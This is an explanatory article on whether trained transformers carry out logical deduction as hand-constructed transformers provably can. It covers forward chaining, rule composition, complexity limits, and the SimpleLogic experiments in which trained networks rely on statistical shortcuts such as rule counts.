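# Do Trained Transformers Reason as Theory Says They Could? Comparing Constructed and Trained Models on Logical Deduction

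## Rule-chaining tasks, transformers, and four senses of a match

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. What a transformer computes depends on its weights, the numbers used in its arithmetic. Theorists can choose these weights by hand, or with a compiler, so that the network provably carries out a logical deduction step by step. The result is a *constructed transformer*, which proves that suitable weights exist. A *trained transformer* gets its weights from gradient descent, a procedure that starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on example problems. This procedure isn't given the theorist's algorithm, so whether training produces something like it is an empirical question.

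To study it, researchers pick a *reference algorithm*, an idealised procedure for the task, and compare it with the trained network's answers, errors or internal states. The usual rival explanation for the network's success is a *shortcut*, a computation that gives right answers on the training distribution but not on every problem in the task.

### Facts, rules and queries

Deduction suits such comparisons because the right answer is never in dispute. Most of the work uses a very plain logic in which statements have no inner structure, so single letters can stand for them. A *fact* is a statement that holds from the start. A *Horn rule* has the form "if A and B and ... then C", with one conclusion and no negation. A *query* asks whether some statement follows. A small problem of this kind:

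- Facts: A, B.
- Rules: A and B give C; C gives D; D and A give E; F gives G.
- Queries: E, G.

*Forward chaining* starts from the facts and repeatedly adds every conclusion whose premises it has already proved. If $S_0$ is the set of facts, each round computes

$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup \{\,c : \text{some rule gives } c \text{ from premises that all lie in } S_t\,\}.$$

Here the first round adds C. The second adds D, which depends on C, and the third adds E. The fourth adds nothing, so the algorithm stops with A, B, C, D and E. The answer to the query E is yes, and the answer to G is no because F is not a fact and no rule concludes it.

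That "no" means "not provable", which is weaker than "provably false". Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, used the same convention, the closed-world assumption, when they trained transformers on problems of this sort written out in simple English. (Their rules could also contain negation, so their task is somewhat wider than Horn rules.)

*Backward chaining* works in the opposite direction, from the query back through the rules to facts that would prove it. Proving E requires D and A. D requires C, which requires A and B. A and B are both facts, so E holds. Proving G requires F, which can't be proved, so the search stops after one rule.

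The *proof depth* of a provable query is the number of rounds of forward chaining needed to reach it, the smallest $t$ with the query in $S_t$. E has depth 3. Vompa and Tammet (2026) point out in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* that direction makes no difference for a provable query, because the shortest derivation is equally long from either end. Direction makes a large difference for an unprovable query, and the literature has no single convention. Vompa and Tammet count the rounds until forward chaining has nothing left to add, which gives G a depth of 3. Clark and colleagues measure how far the failed proof attempt gets, which gives G a depth of 1. Tables of accuracy by depth can therefore put the same unprovable problem in different columns, depending on the convention used. The choice also affects what a network can learn. Vompa and Tammet found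 that when randomly generated problems were balanced by backward depth, the unprovable ones were still concentrated at shallow forward depths, so a network could partly infer the answer from the complexity of the rule graph.

The problems in these studies are only slightly larger than the A-to-G example. Vompa and Tammet trained models on problems with up to 30 statements, rules with one to three premises, and depths up to 6. An ordinary program can solve these easily. Dowling and Gallier showed in 1984 that the time needed to decide such problems grows only linearly with input size, a result that *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (2026) uses for checking survey records.

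### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (256 of them in Vompa and Tammet's models), and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the *residual stream* and described it as a communication channel, because what one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless a layer in between removes it.

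A layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions. *Feed-forward blocks* transform the vector at one position without access to any other. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified and without a rescaling step, a layer updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two stages:

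$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, x_j W^{h}, \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + g(x_i' W_{\text{in}})\,W_{\text{out}}.$$

The attention weight $a^h_{ij}$ sets how much head $h$ takes from position $j$ when updating position $i$. The network computes these weights from the vectors afresh for each input, and for each $i$ they add up to 1. The matrix $W^h$ determines which part of the information the head carries over. In the second stage, where $g$ is a simple non-linear function, the network could check, for example, whether both premises have arrived. For the rule "A and B give C", a head could bring the status of A and B to the position of C, and a feed-forward block there could mark C as proved. The question here is whether trained networks do anything like this.

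The condition $j \le i$ in the first sum is the *causal mask*, which lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. Models that generate text normally have it, since they learn by predicting the next token. If the query comes last in the text, the network computes the same thing at the positions of the facts and rules whatever the query is, so any work that depends on the query has to happen at the end. The order of the rules also matters. If "C gives D" comes before "A and B give C", the positions of the earlier rule cannot use the fact that C follows from the later one. Not all models in this literature have this restriction. Clark and colleagues used RoBERTa, which has no causal mask, and Vompa and Tammet compared the ordinary mask with a version that lifts it over the problem statement.

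A *forward pass* is one run through all the layers. If the network must answer immediately, it has only one pass, and steps that depend on one another have to fit into successive layers. Vompa and Tammet's standard model has eight layers. With *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps, perhaps C, then D, then E in the example, before its answer. Each written token joins the input for the next forward pass, so the network no longer has to hold the written results internally.

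### What counts as a match

A trained transformer can match a reference algorithm by giving the same answers, making the same errors, computing the same intermediate results, or having the same causal structure. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

The weakest sense of a match is giving the same answers. Forward and backward chaining both answer yes for A, B, C, D and E and no for F and G. Each proves a query exactly when a proof exists (backward chaining needs a guard against going in circles when the rules form a loop), so we can't tell from any list of questions and answers which one produced it. *Rule composition*, which joins rules into longer ones, also gets every query right. For example, it combines "C gives D" and "D and A give E" into "C and A give E", then combines that with "A and B give C" to get "A and B give E". It can halve the remaining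 chain at each step. Clark and colleagues reported 99% accuracy but claimed only that their models emulated the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, leaving open whether the network was "reasoning". The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called this kind of agreement weak equivalence, and reserved strong equivalence for systems that also share the algorithm and the functional architecture. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) uses this distinction to compare machines with people.

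A real test is also finite, so an incorrect procedure can pass it. One such shortcut answers yes if the query is a fact, or if some rule that concludes it has a fact among its premises. It answers yes to E, because A is a fact, and no to G, so it scores 100% on a test made up of those two queries. It fails on D, because D's only premise is C, which is not a fact.

This is where errors become informative. An exact algorithm makes none, so the comparison needs a reference that fails in some definite way. One candidate is forward chaining that stops after two rounds. It proves D and misses E. Over the seven possible queries, A to G, the two-round algorithm and the shortcut both score six out of seven, and accuracy cannot tell them apart, but they go wrong in different places. *Error agreement* puts a number on this: it measures how far two reasoners succeed and fail on the same problems, beyond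 what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who call it error consistency, compute it as

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2),$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of problems that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. In the example the two procedures are both right on five queries out of seven and never wrong together, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 35/49$. Chance alone would give $c_{\text{exp}} = 37/49$. That makes $\kappa$ about −0.17, slightly less agreement than between two reasoners whose errors have nothing to do with each other. If both reasoners are perfect the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes, the measure is then undefined.

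Geirhos and colleagues introduced the measure to compare image classifiers with people. For line drawings, and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the networks agreed strongly with each other, but their agreement with human observers was close to zero. They treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two different sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. Different algorithms can also share errors in deduction. Backward chaining misses E if it stops after two rule steps, just as two-round forward chaining does. To distinguish the two algorithms, one has to limit something that they use differently. Suppose the problem also contains the irrelevant rules "A gives H" and "B gives J", and each algorithm may apply only three rules. Forward chaining can use all three to derive C, H and J and never reach E. Backward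 chaining from E doesn't need the rules for H or J, so three rules are just enough.

Intermediate results distinguish the two directions more directly. With the query G, forward chaining still proves C, D and E, while backward chaining considers only G and F. If the network's activations encode that D holds during a run on the query G, that is evidence of something like forward chaining. Researchers look for such intermediate results with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from the activations. But a probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that quantity. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network in which a probe succeeds on information that, by design, does not affect the output.

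A match in causal structure requires the network's intermediate results to affect later ones as the algorithm specifies. Geiger and colleagues explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $x+y$ at some internal location and then adds $z$. To test this, one can run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the contents of that location with what the network computed there for (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the sum for either input. This kind of replacement is a form of *patching*. For the deduction problem, one would run the network once with the facts A and B and once with A alone, so that C is no longer provable, and then copy the supposed record of C from the second run into the first. If the network matches the algorithm, its answer to E should change from yes to no, and its answer to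 B should stay the same. A network that uses the shortcut does not use C to compute E, so its answer to E would remain yes.

Strictly, the prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report the share of replacements that give the predicted output, so a match can be partial. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on inferences between sentences containing words like "every", "some" and "not". A transformer built on BERT scored 88% on these inferences and realised part of the causal structure of the logical procedure behind the data. A recurrent network scored 46% and showed none of that structure.

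### Predicting what has not been tested

Identifying the algorithm a network runs is worth the effort because it lets us predict how the network will do on problems nobody has tried. Test accuracy carries over to other problems only if they resemble those in the test. If a network ran forward chaining for six rounds, we could predict that it would fail on chains of seven and that new letters or irrelevant rules would not affect its accuracy. If it ran the shortcut, we could predict errors as early as depth 2. A network might score 99% on the training distribution with either algorithm.

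Networks that all score highly on familiar data can behave differently on new data, as an experiment on a simpler task shows. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. In the training data, a string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could classify every string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on fresh strings of the same kind. On strings like ")(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some networks rejected them, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted them, as counting would. A third group used only the first symbol. They could not have been using that rule on the original data, where it gets half the negative cases wrong.

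Li and colleagues could often predict whether a network would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting violations on the original data usually did. But when they switched such heads off, they found that some had been suppressing the nesting rule, so the presence of these heads predicted the networks' behavior well but explained it poorly.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) more firmly supports using causes to predict a model's behaviour. Across five language tasks, the researchers tried to predict whether a model's answer would be correct after the kind of input changed. Their best method checked whether the model had computed the intermediate quantities that its correct answers depended on, according to earlier interventions. On a standard measure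 of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, it beat previous methods by an average of 13.84%. The two results are compatible, because a trace with no causal role can still predict behaviour across a population of similar networks. For a single model on unfamiliar problems, though, the quantities its answers depend on seem to be more reliable predictors.

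## What hand-set weights can compute, and which errors they predict

Forward chaining suits a transformer because it checks every rule in parallel in each round, much as a transformer updates every position in parallel in each layer. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) used this similarity to hand-set the weights of BERT, a language model without a causal mask. They proved that a BERT with $n$ layers can solve every problem in their collection that takes at most $n-2$ rounds.

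The collection is called SimpleLogic, and its statements have the form "Alice is happy". Vompa and Tammet later used the same procedures to generate their training problems, so both sets have the same limits of up to 30 statements, one to three premises per rule, and proof depths up to 6. Every problem has at least one fact and up to four times as many rules as statements.

### One round of forward chaining per layer

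The first layer of the constructed transformer parses the text. Each statement has a *signature*, a unit vector that identifies it. Zhang and colleagues drew signatures at random until the dot product of any two, a measure of their similarity, was below 0.5. A signature's dot product with itself is 1. The layer stores each rule at the separator that follows it, using three slots for premises and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature and a truth value, which is 1 for a proved statement and 0 otherwise. The slots take up 256 of the 768 numbers in BERT's vectors, and the rest stay at zero.

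Everything else goes into the same format:

- If a rule has only one or two premises, dummy premises that always hold fill the empty slots.
- The fact A becomes the rule "true gives A".
- The query E becomes the rule "E gives E", stored at the first position of the input, where the network produces its answer.
- Every premise also gets a dummy rule such as "false gives F", stored at the word itself.

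Each of the following layers carries out one round of forward chaining. Its attention heads check the premises. There are three of them, one for each premise slot, and they compare the premise with the conclusions stored at all positions. For a premise $p$ and a stored conclusion $c$, the score is

$$s(p,c) = \beta\left(\sigma_p \cdot \sigma_c + \tfrac{1}{4} v_c\right),$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_c$ are the signatures, $v_c$ is the truth value of the conclusion and $\beta$ is a large constant. A conclusion about some other statement scores at most $\tfrac{3}{4}\beta$. A conclusion about the right statement scores $\beta$ if the network hasn't proved it yet and $\tfrac{5}{4}\beta$ if it has. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so with a large enough $\beta$ nearly all the weight goes to the best match, and the head copies the truth value from there. The copied value is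 at least 0.8 if some rule has already proved the premise, and at most 0.2 if none has.

The dummy rule "false gives F" matters because attention weights must add up to 1. In the example with the statements A to G, no other rule has F as its conclusion. Without the dummy, the head would have to take its value from some other statement, perhaps a proved one, and G could be marked provable.

The feed-forward block then combines the premises. It adds up the three copied values to get $u$ and sets the truth value of the conclusion to

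$$v_{\text{new}} = 10\,\big[\max(0,\,u-2.3) - \max(0,\,u-2.4)\big].$$

If all three premises hold, $u$ is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any of them fails, $u$ is at most 2.2 and the result is exactly 0. The block therefore also removes the imprecision of the attention step, which could otherwise build up from layer to layer. Finally, it resets the premise values to zero, and the next layer looks them up again.

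In the A-to-G example, layer 1 parses the problem, layers 2, 3 and 4 prove C, D and E, and layer 5 copies the result for E to the query's position. The 2 in $n-2$ accounts for the first layer, which parses, and the last, which reads off the answer. All the layers in between have identical weights.

Zhang and colleagues also implemented the construction in the standard 12-layer BERT. The resulting model solved every SimpleLogic-style problem up to depth 10, using a small proportion of its parameters. The problems in SimpleLogic itself would need only eight layers.

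### Joining rules to save layers

Rule composition is faster than running one round of forward chaining per layer. Suppose A is a fact and the rules form a chain from A to B to C to D to E. Forward chaining needs four rounds to prove E, while rule composition needs two. The first round of composition joins neighbouring rules to give A to C, B to D and C to E, and the second joins A to C with C to E to give A to E. The longest available rule doubles in length each round, so a chain of $k$ rules takes about $\log_2 k$ rounds instead of $k$.

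Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, built a transformer that solves a task they call $k$-hop. The input is a string of letters. One hop goes from a letter to its most recent earlier occurrence and then to the letter right after that. In the string *baebcabebdea*, the last letter is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *b*, so one hop gives *b*. The most recent *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so two hops give *c*. Each adjacent pair of letters acts like a rule with one premise, and $k$ hops follow a chain of $k$ such rules.

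Their construction has $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers with one attention head each, and it works with a causal mask. The first layer copies to each position the letter before it. In the second layer, each position finds the end point of its own first hop and stores a pointer to it. After that, every layer doubles the reach of the pointers: a position looks up the place its pointer leads to, and copies the pointer stored there. If both pointers cover four hops, the new one covers eight. Sixteen hops therefore take six layers. (Between powers of two the formula looks slightly optimistic. In the published proof the pointers of an $L$-layer network reach $2^{L-2}$ hops, so three hops would need four layers, and the formula gives three.)

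There is also an argument that far fewer layers would not be enough. Sanford and colleagues showed that a network of computers exchanging messages in rounds can simulate a transformer of limited width, using a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers. A common conjecture is that such computers need a logarithmic number of rounds to tell one large cycle from two cycles of half the size. If this is true, the number of layers needed for $k$-hop grows at least in proportion to $\log k$, provided that $k$ grows with the input length and the transformer isn't too wide.

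They then trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with $k$ from 0 to 16. The four-layer network did well on every $k$ up to 4, the five-layer network up to 8 and the six-layer network up to 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a network could follow, which fits composition but not a method that follows one hop per layer. The attention patterns also corresponded closely to the construction's intermediate pointers, though this doesn't show that the network's answer depends on those pointers. The training may also have helped, because each network learned all values of $k$ together, so the answers after 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops were themselves training targets.

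In $k$-hop, each position has only one successor, but rules can branch, so the task becomes finding whether any path leads from a fact to the query. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives a construction that determines whether one node of a directed graph can be reached from another. It needs $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers for $n$ nodes, and an input whose length grows with the cube of $n$. For a thousand statements that is 38 layers, where the layer-by-layer forward chainer could need about a thousand. For 30 statements it is 28 layers, slightly fewer than the 31 that forward chaining needs for the longest possible chain, but far more than the eight it needs at depth 6. At the sizes researchers usually test, this construction therefore saves few or no layers. A trained network may find a solution with fewer layers, as the $k$-hop results suggest.

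Composition has to keep track of many more rules when rules have several premises. When every rule has one premise, a composed rule is a pair of statements, and 30 statements allow only 900 pairs. With more premises, "A and B give C" and "C and D give E" combine into "A, B and D give E". Any set of statements could end up as the premises of some composed rule, and 30 statements have over a billion subsets. If each premise of a three-premise rule can be derived by either of two rules, there are also eight ways to replace all three premises. Forward chaining avoids this growth because it only has to record which statements it has proved.

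### Limits for problems of growing size

Both constructions need more layers for longer chains. Complexity theory gives reasons to think that every choice of weights has this problem.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) considers transformers with a fixed number of layers, in which the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It proves that threshold circuits of fixed depth can simulate all of these transformers. Each gate in such a circuit checks whether the number of ones among its inputs reaches some threshold. The circuit's size may grow polynomially with the input length, but the longest path through it may not grow. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰, so these transformers can't solve anything outside it.

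Deduction with Horn rules is probably outside TC⁰. A query is unprovable exactly when the facts and rules are consistent with its being false, so provability is a case of *Horn satisfiability*. That problem is P-complete, which means that every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into it efficiently. If TC⁰ contained Horn satisfiability, it would contain all of those problems. Hardly anyone expects this, but nobody has ruled it out.

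Even plain chains are probably too hard for a fixed number of layers. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues this for undirected graphs, where the task is to decide whether two nodes are connected. The argument relies on a stronger conjecture, that fixed-depth threshold circuits can't decide connectivity. If the number of layers can grow logarithmically, transformers can handle chains, as *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves, but probably not Horn rules in general, which can have several premises. Transformers of logarithmic depth also belong to a class of highly parallel computations (TC¹), and if a P-complete problem such as Horn inference were in that class, every polynomial-time problem would be too. Rule composition therefore probably can't be extended to handle several premises in logarithmic depth in the worst case.

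These results apply to inputs of growing length, and Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly leave open whether practical transformers can solve hard problems when the input is small. The results also concern exact solutions, so a network that fails only on rare, contrived problems does not contradict them, though Merrill and Sabharwal add that even approximate solutions are known to be hard for some problems. The limits for deduction depend on unproved assumptions. They also hold only for a single forward pass, so they don't cover a model that conditions on its own earlier output. With written steps, theorists have built transformers even for satisfiability problems beyond Horn rules.

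The limits do not apply to problems of bounded size. With 30 statements and at least one fact, forward chaining can prove at most 29 new statements, so it stops within 29 rounds. By the $n-2$ count, 31 layers are enough for every such problem, however the rules are arranged. The P-completeness of Horn satisfiability therefore does not explain why a trained model fails on SimpleLogic.

### What a trained network would do if it ran the algorithm

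Suppose a trained transformer ran the forward-chaining construction and had enough layers for $R$ rounds. It would answer every query correctly up to depth $R$. At greater depths it would get every provable query wrong and every unprovable one right, for 50% accuracy on a balanced test. Since it would be right about unprovable queries at any depth, a study's definition of depth doesn't matter for them. We can't predict $R$, because a trained network might use several layers for parsing. But a gradual decline in accuracy with depth would count against the construction, wherever the decline begins.

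Comparing networks of different depths helps separate the two algorithms. An extra layer should give a forward chainer one more round, but it should double the reach of a network that composes rules. The $n-2$ in the theorem does not limit transformers in general. For chains of single-premise rules, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the maximum for $L$ attention layers between $2^{L-1}-1$ and $(3^{L-1}-1)/2$ steps, depending on the order of the rules. A network that solves chains longer than its number of layers is therefore not running the Zhang construction, but it may well be running another exact algorithm.

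How researchers sample the problems should make no difference. The construction uses only the facts, the rules and the query, so two problems within its depth limit are equally easy for it, wherever they come from. Shortcuts don't have this property. For example, adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more provable statements, and a network can do better than chance just by counting rules. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this follows from the logic and isn't a flaw of one dataset. How much the count gives away does depend on the dataset, though. Changing the sampling procedure should therefore hurt a network that counts rules and leave an exact one at 100%. (Their trained BERT lost accuracy.)

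The number of premises should affect the two algorithms differently. The forward-chaining construction checks up to three premises in parallel, so a three-premise rule takes no more steps than a one-premise rule. A network that composes rules has to track growing sets of premises. With limited width, it should fail at smaller depths when rules have three premises than when they have one.

This comparison is hard to carry out because the number of premises is itself a clue to the answer. A rule with three premises is less likely to apply than a rule with one, so problems with longer rules have fewer provable queries. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this correlation in their data by measuring average rule length, counting each fact as a rule of length one. A network that relied on this clue would also respond to the number of premises. To distinguish it from a network that composes rules, one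 would have to balance provable and unprovable queries at each rule length and keep depth constant.

The last prediction is that the errors will all go in one direction. The construction marks a statement as proved only if some rule concludes it from premises that are already marked, so stopping too early can leave out marks but can't add false ones. A depth-limited forward chainer that answers "unprovable" by default will therefore call some provable statements unprovable, but never the reverse. This doesn't distinguish forward chaining from composition, because every composed rule also follows from the original ones. The prediction also depends on the default, since a procedure that answered "provable" until it had exhausted the search would make the opposite errors.

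Even so, one-sidedness is a demanding test, since a shortcut based on counting wouldn't necessarily satisfy it. Vompa and Tammet sorted the errors of their trained models into missed and hallucinated deductions. Most were hallucinated deductions, which a truncated forward chainer can't make, until the researchers added training problems in pairs that looked nearly the same but had opposite answers.

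### Why the two kinds of theorem carry over differently

Zhang and colleagues proved that some setting of BERT's weights solves the problems, but this existence proof gives no reason to expect training to find that setting or one near it. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that no setting of the weights lets a fixed-depth transformer solve problems outside TC⁰. Since gradient descent can only arrive at one of the possible settings, this limit applies to every trained model that meets the theorem's conditions.

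Researchers who construct these networks generally acknowledge that showing a solution exists does not show that training will find it. Zhang and colleagues say so about their own theorem. Sanford and colleagues, whose trained networks did resemble their construction, still list a theory of how training finds such solutions as an open problem. A result about learning needs assumptions about the training data, while an existence proof does not. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity, But Only with the Right Data* (2025) states this condition in its title.

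An existence proof can rule out the architecture as the cause of a failure. If a trained 12-layer BERT fails at depth 5, the cause can't be too few layers or vectors that are too small, because the constructed transformer has the same architecture and succeeds. The failure must come from the training procedure or the data.

Because an impossibility theorem covers every trained model, a trained model's success can also be evidence about the problem it solves. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training transformers on a problem that theorists believe lies outside TC⁰. If a network then generalised perfectly to harder instances than it had seen, that would hint that the problem lies inside TC⁰ after all. It would not be proof, because the theorem covers inputs of every length and an experiment tests them only up to some length.

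## Accuracy when the same task is sampled differently

In 2020 the case that transformers could learn deduction looked strong. Clark and colleagues described their trained networks as limited "soft theorem provers". They trained one network on proofs up to depth 3 and tested it on deeper problems, where it scored 98.8% at depth 4 and 97.6% at depth 5. It also made no mistakes on a well-known logic puzzle from outside the project, about which birds can fly.

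Some of the weaker networks failed roughly as a depth-limited reasoner should. A network trained on depths 0 and 1 scored 99.0% at depth 1 but 36.8% at depth 2. From depth 2 on, its scores stayed within three points of those of a network that had only learned to look up the listed facts and treated everything else as false. Both scored below 50% because most of the deeper queries were about provable statements. A network trained up to depth 2 declined more gradually, to 71.1% at depth 3 and 43.4% at depth 4.

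When the researchers deleted a sentence that every proof of a statement needed, the answer changed from true to false, as it should have, in 81% of cases. A theorem prover would score 100%. On the largest of four hand-written rule sets about electric circuits, the network trained up to depth 5 scored 76.7%, well below the 97.5% of the one trained up to depth 1. Almost all the failures of the networks trained to greater depths involved a kind of query that was very rare in the training data.

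The circuit result suggests testing whether accuracy drops when the task stays the same and only the program that generates the problems changes. An exact procedure's accuracy would not drop.

### Two generators for one task

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on SimpleLogic in 2022. They wanted problems of all sizes, so they used two generators instead of drawing uniformly from the whole collection. Large problems so outnumber small ones that over 99.99% of uniform draws would have 30 statements and 120 rules.

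*Rule-priority* sampling (RP) first picks the number of statements, facts and rules, then draws the facts, rules and query at random. It then computes the answer by forward chaining.

*Label-priority* sampling (LP) works in the opposite order. It first randomly labels each statement as provable or unprovable, then adds facts and rules that fit the labels. It arranges the statements in layers, and the provable ones in the bottom layer become the facts. Each statement higher up gets a rule whose premises come from the layer below and share its label. LP then adds random rules, except any that would derive an unprovable statement from provable ones. In the A-to-G example, it would label A to E as provable and F and G as unprovable, and then reject a rule such as "A gives F".

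Each generator can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, so the generators differ only in how often they produce each one. The researchers sampled 40,000 problems per depth with each generator (their preprint gives 80,000), set some aside for testing and trained a 12-layer BERT on the rest. They also trained a BERT on a mixture of problems from both generators. The last column of the table uses LP\*, a slightly altered LP that tends to give statements more alternative proofs. In the column headings, the training data come before the arrow and the test data after it. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

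| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

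The BERT with hand-set weights has the same architecture and would score 100% in every cell. The trained networks come close only on the kind of data they were trained on. The RP network scores 95.5% on RP problems of depth 6 but 57.3% on LP problems of the same depth, so a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation.

On RP problems, the LP network's accuracy falls from 97.3% at depth 0 to 53.0% at depth 2, then rises to 69.2% at depth 6. A depth-limited forward chainer would not produce this curve on balanced data, because beyond its limit it would get only the unprovable queries right and stay at 50%.

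This inference assumes a balance between provable and unprovable queries, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the balance at each depth. If the share of unprovable queries grew with depth, a reasoner that stopped early would also seem to improve. However, the same network scores at least 99.0% on LP problems at every depth, and a reasoner that stopped early could do that only if nearly all the deep LP queries were unprovable. Yet if the network carried out six rounds on LP problems, it shouldn't get a third of the RP problems wrong at depth 1, where one round is enough.

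A network trained on both RP and LP did well on the two together, but its accuracy fell to 55.2% on LP\* at depth 6. The extra proofs in LP\* make no difference to forward chaining, which needs only one. The researchers found no evidence that adding more generators would eventually produce a network that reasons. T5, another pretrained transformer, behaved similarly to BERT.

The network trained on both RP and LP shows why this kind of test can count against a match but can't establish one. It would have passed if tested only on RP and LP, and if it had also passed on LP\*, it might still have failed on a fourth generator. Even a network that passed on every generator could be using forward chaining, backward chaining or rule composition. A failure is much more decisive, because a network that ran any of these algorithms correctly on all of SimpleLogic would get every problem right. BERT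 did not, though its errors don't show what it was computing.

### The number of rules as a clue

BERT uses the number of rules as one cue to whether a query is provable. In RP data, 49.9% of queries are provable among problems with 38 rules, compared with 92.7% among those with 80. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in LP data and in uniform samples, but the curve has a different shape in each. A network that has learned this relationship from one generator will therefore apply the wrong curve to data from another.

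To check that BERT relies on the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced version of RP in which half of the queries are provable at every rule count up to 80. That range covers 90% of RP problems. At depth 6, BERT trained on RP scored 88.3% on the balanced problems and 95.5% on ordinary ones.

The researchers say that only reliance on the rule count can explain this drop. That claim seems slightly too strong. Balancing gives more weight to unprovable queries with many rules and provable queries with few, and these may simply be harder. A second network, which they trained on balanced data, also did worse on the balanced test (94.4%) than on ordinary RP (97.0%). But it lost only 2.6 points, while the first network lost 7.2, so most of the first network's drop probably does come from relying on the rule count.

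Removing the rule-count clue during training also raised accuracy on LP problems, from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6 and from 75.0% to 81.3% at depth 5. Both gains close about a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the rule count explains part of the failure, but most of it remains unexplained.

The obvious next step would be to balance the other clues too, such as the number of facts and the average length of the rules. The trouble is the cost. Suppose a share $p$ of the problems with some feature is provable, and $p$ is above one half. To get a balanced set without losing any of the problems' variety in that feature, one has to generate extra problems until the unprovable ones can fill half the places. The number of problems to generate grows by a factor of

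$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

Among RP problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are provable, so balancing provable and unprovable problems without shrinking the dataset requires generating roughly 5.5 times as many. If the average rule length is also between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are provable and the factor is 20. If the problem also has exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are provable and the factor is nearly 56. Each factor applies to one combination of features, and the most lopsided combination determines how many problems must be generated for the whole dataset. Balancing the rule count alone, and only up to 80 rules, already required generating 5.6 million problems, ten times the usual number. Going up to 110 rules would have required more than a hundred times the usual number.

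The list of possible clues has no obvious end, because any statistic that correlates with the answer can serve as one, including combinations that no researcher has thought of. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call it infeasible to remove all such statistics at once. However, their estimate of the effort required applies to discarding surplus problems from a random sample. Other methods can also weaken clues, such as the pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers that Vompa and Tammet later used.

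### Counting minus signs

Simpler tasks leave fewer candidates for what a network has learned. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, a separate project from SimpleLogic, gave transformers chains of assignments in shuffled order, for example:

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b.

Every variable is either 1 or −1, and the network has to give the value of each. Following the chain from a gives b = −1, then c = −1, then d = 1. Each step resembles applying a rule with one premise. The chains in the main experiments had 12 variables.

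Counting the minus signs in the whole problem is a quicker way to find the last variable, which is the only one that appears just once. Its value is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. The example has two minus signs, so d must be 1.

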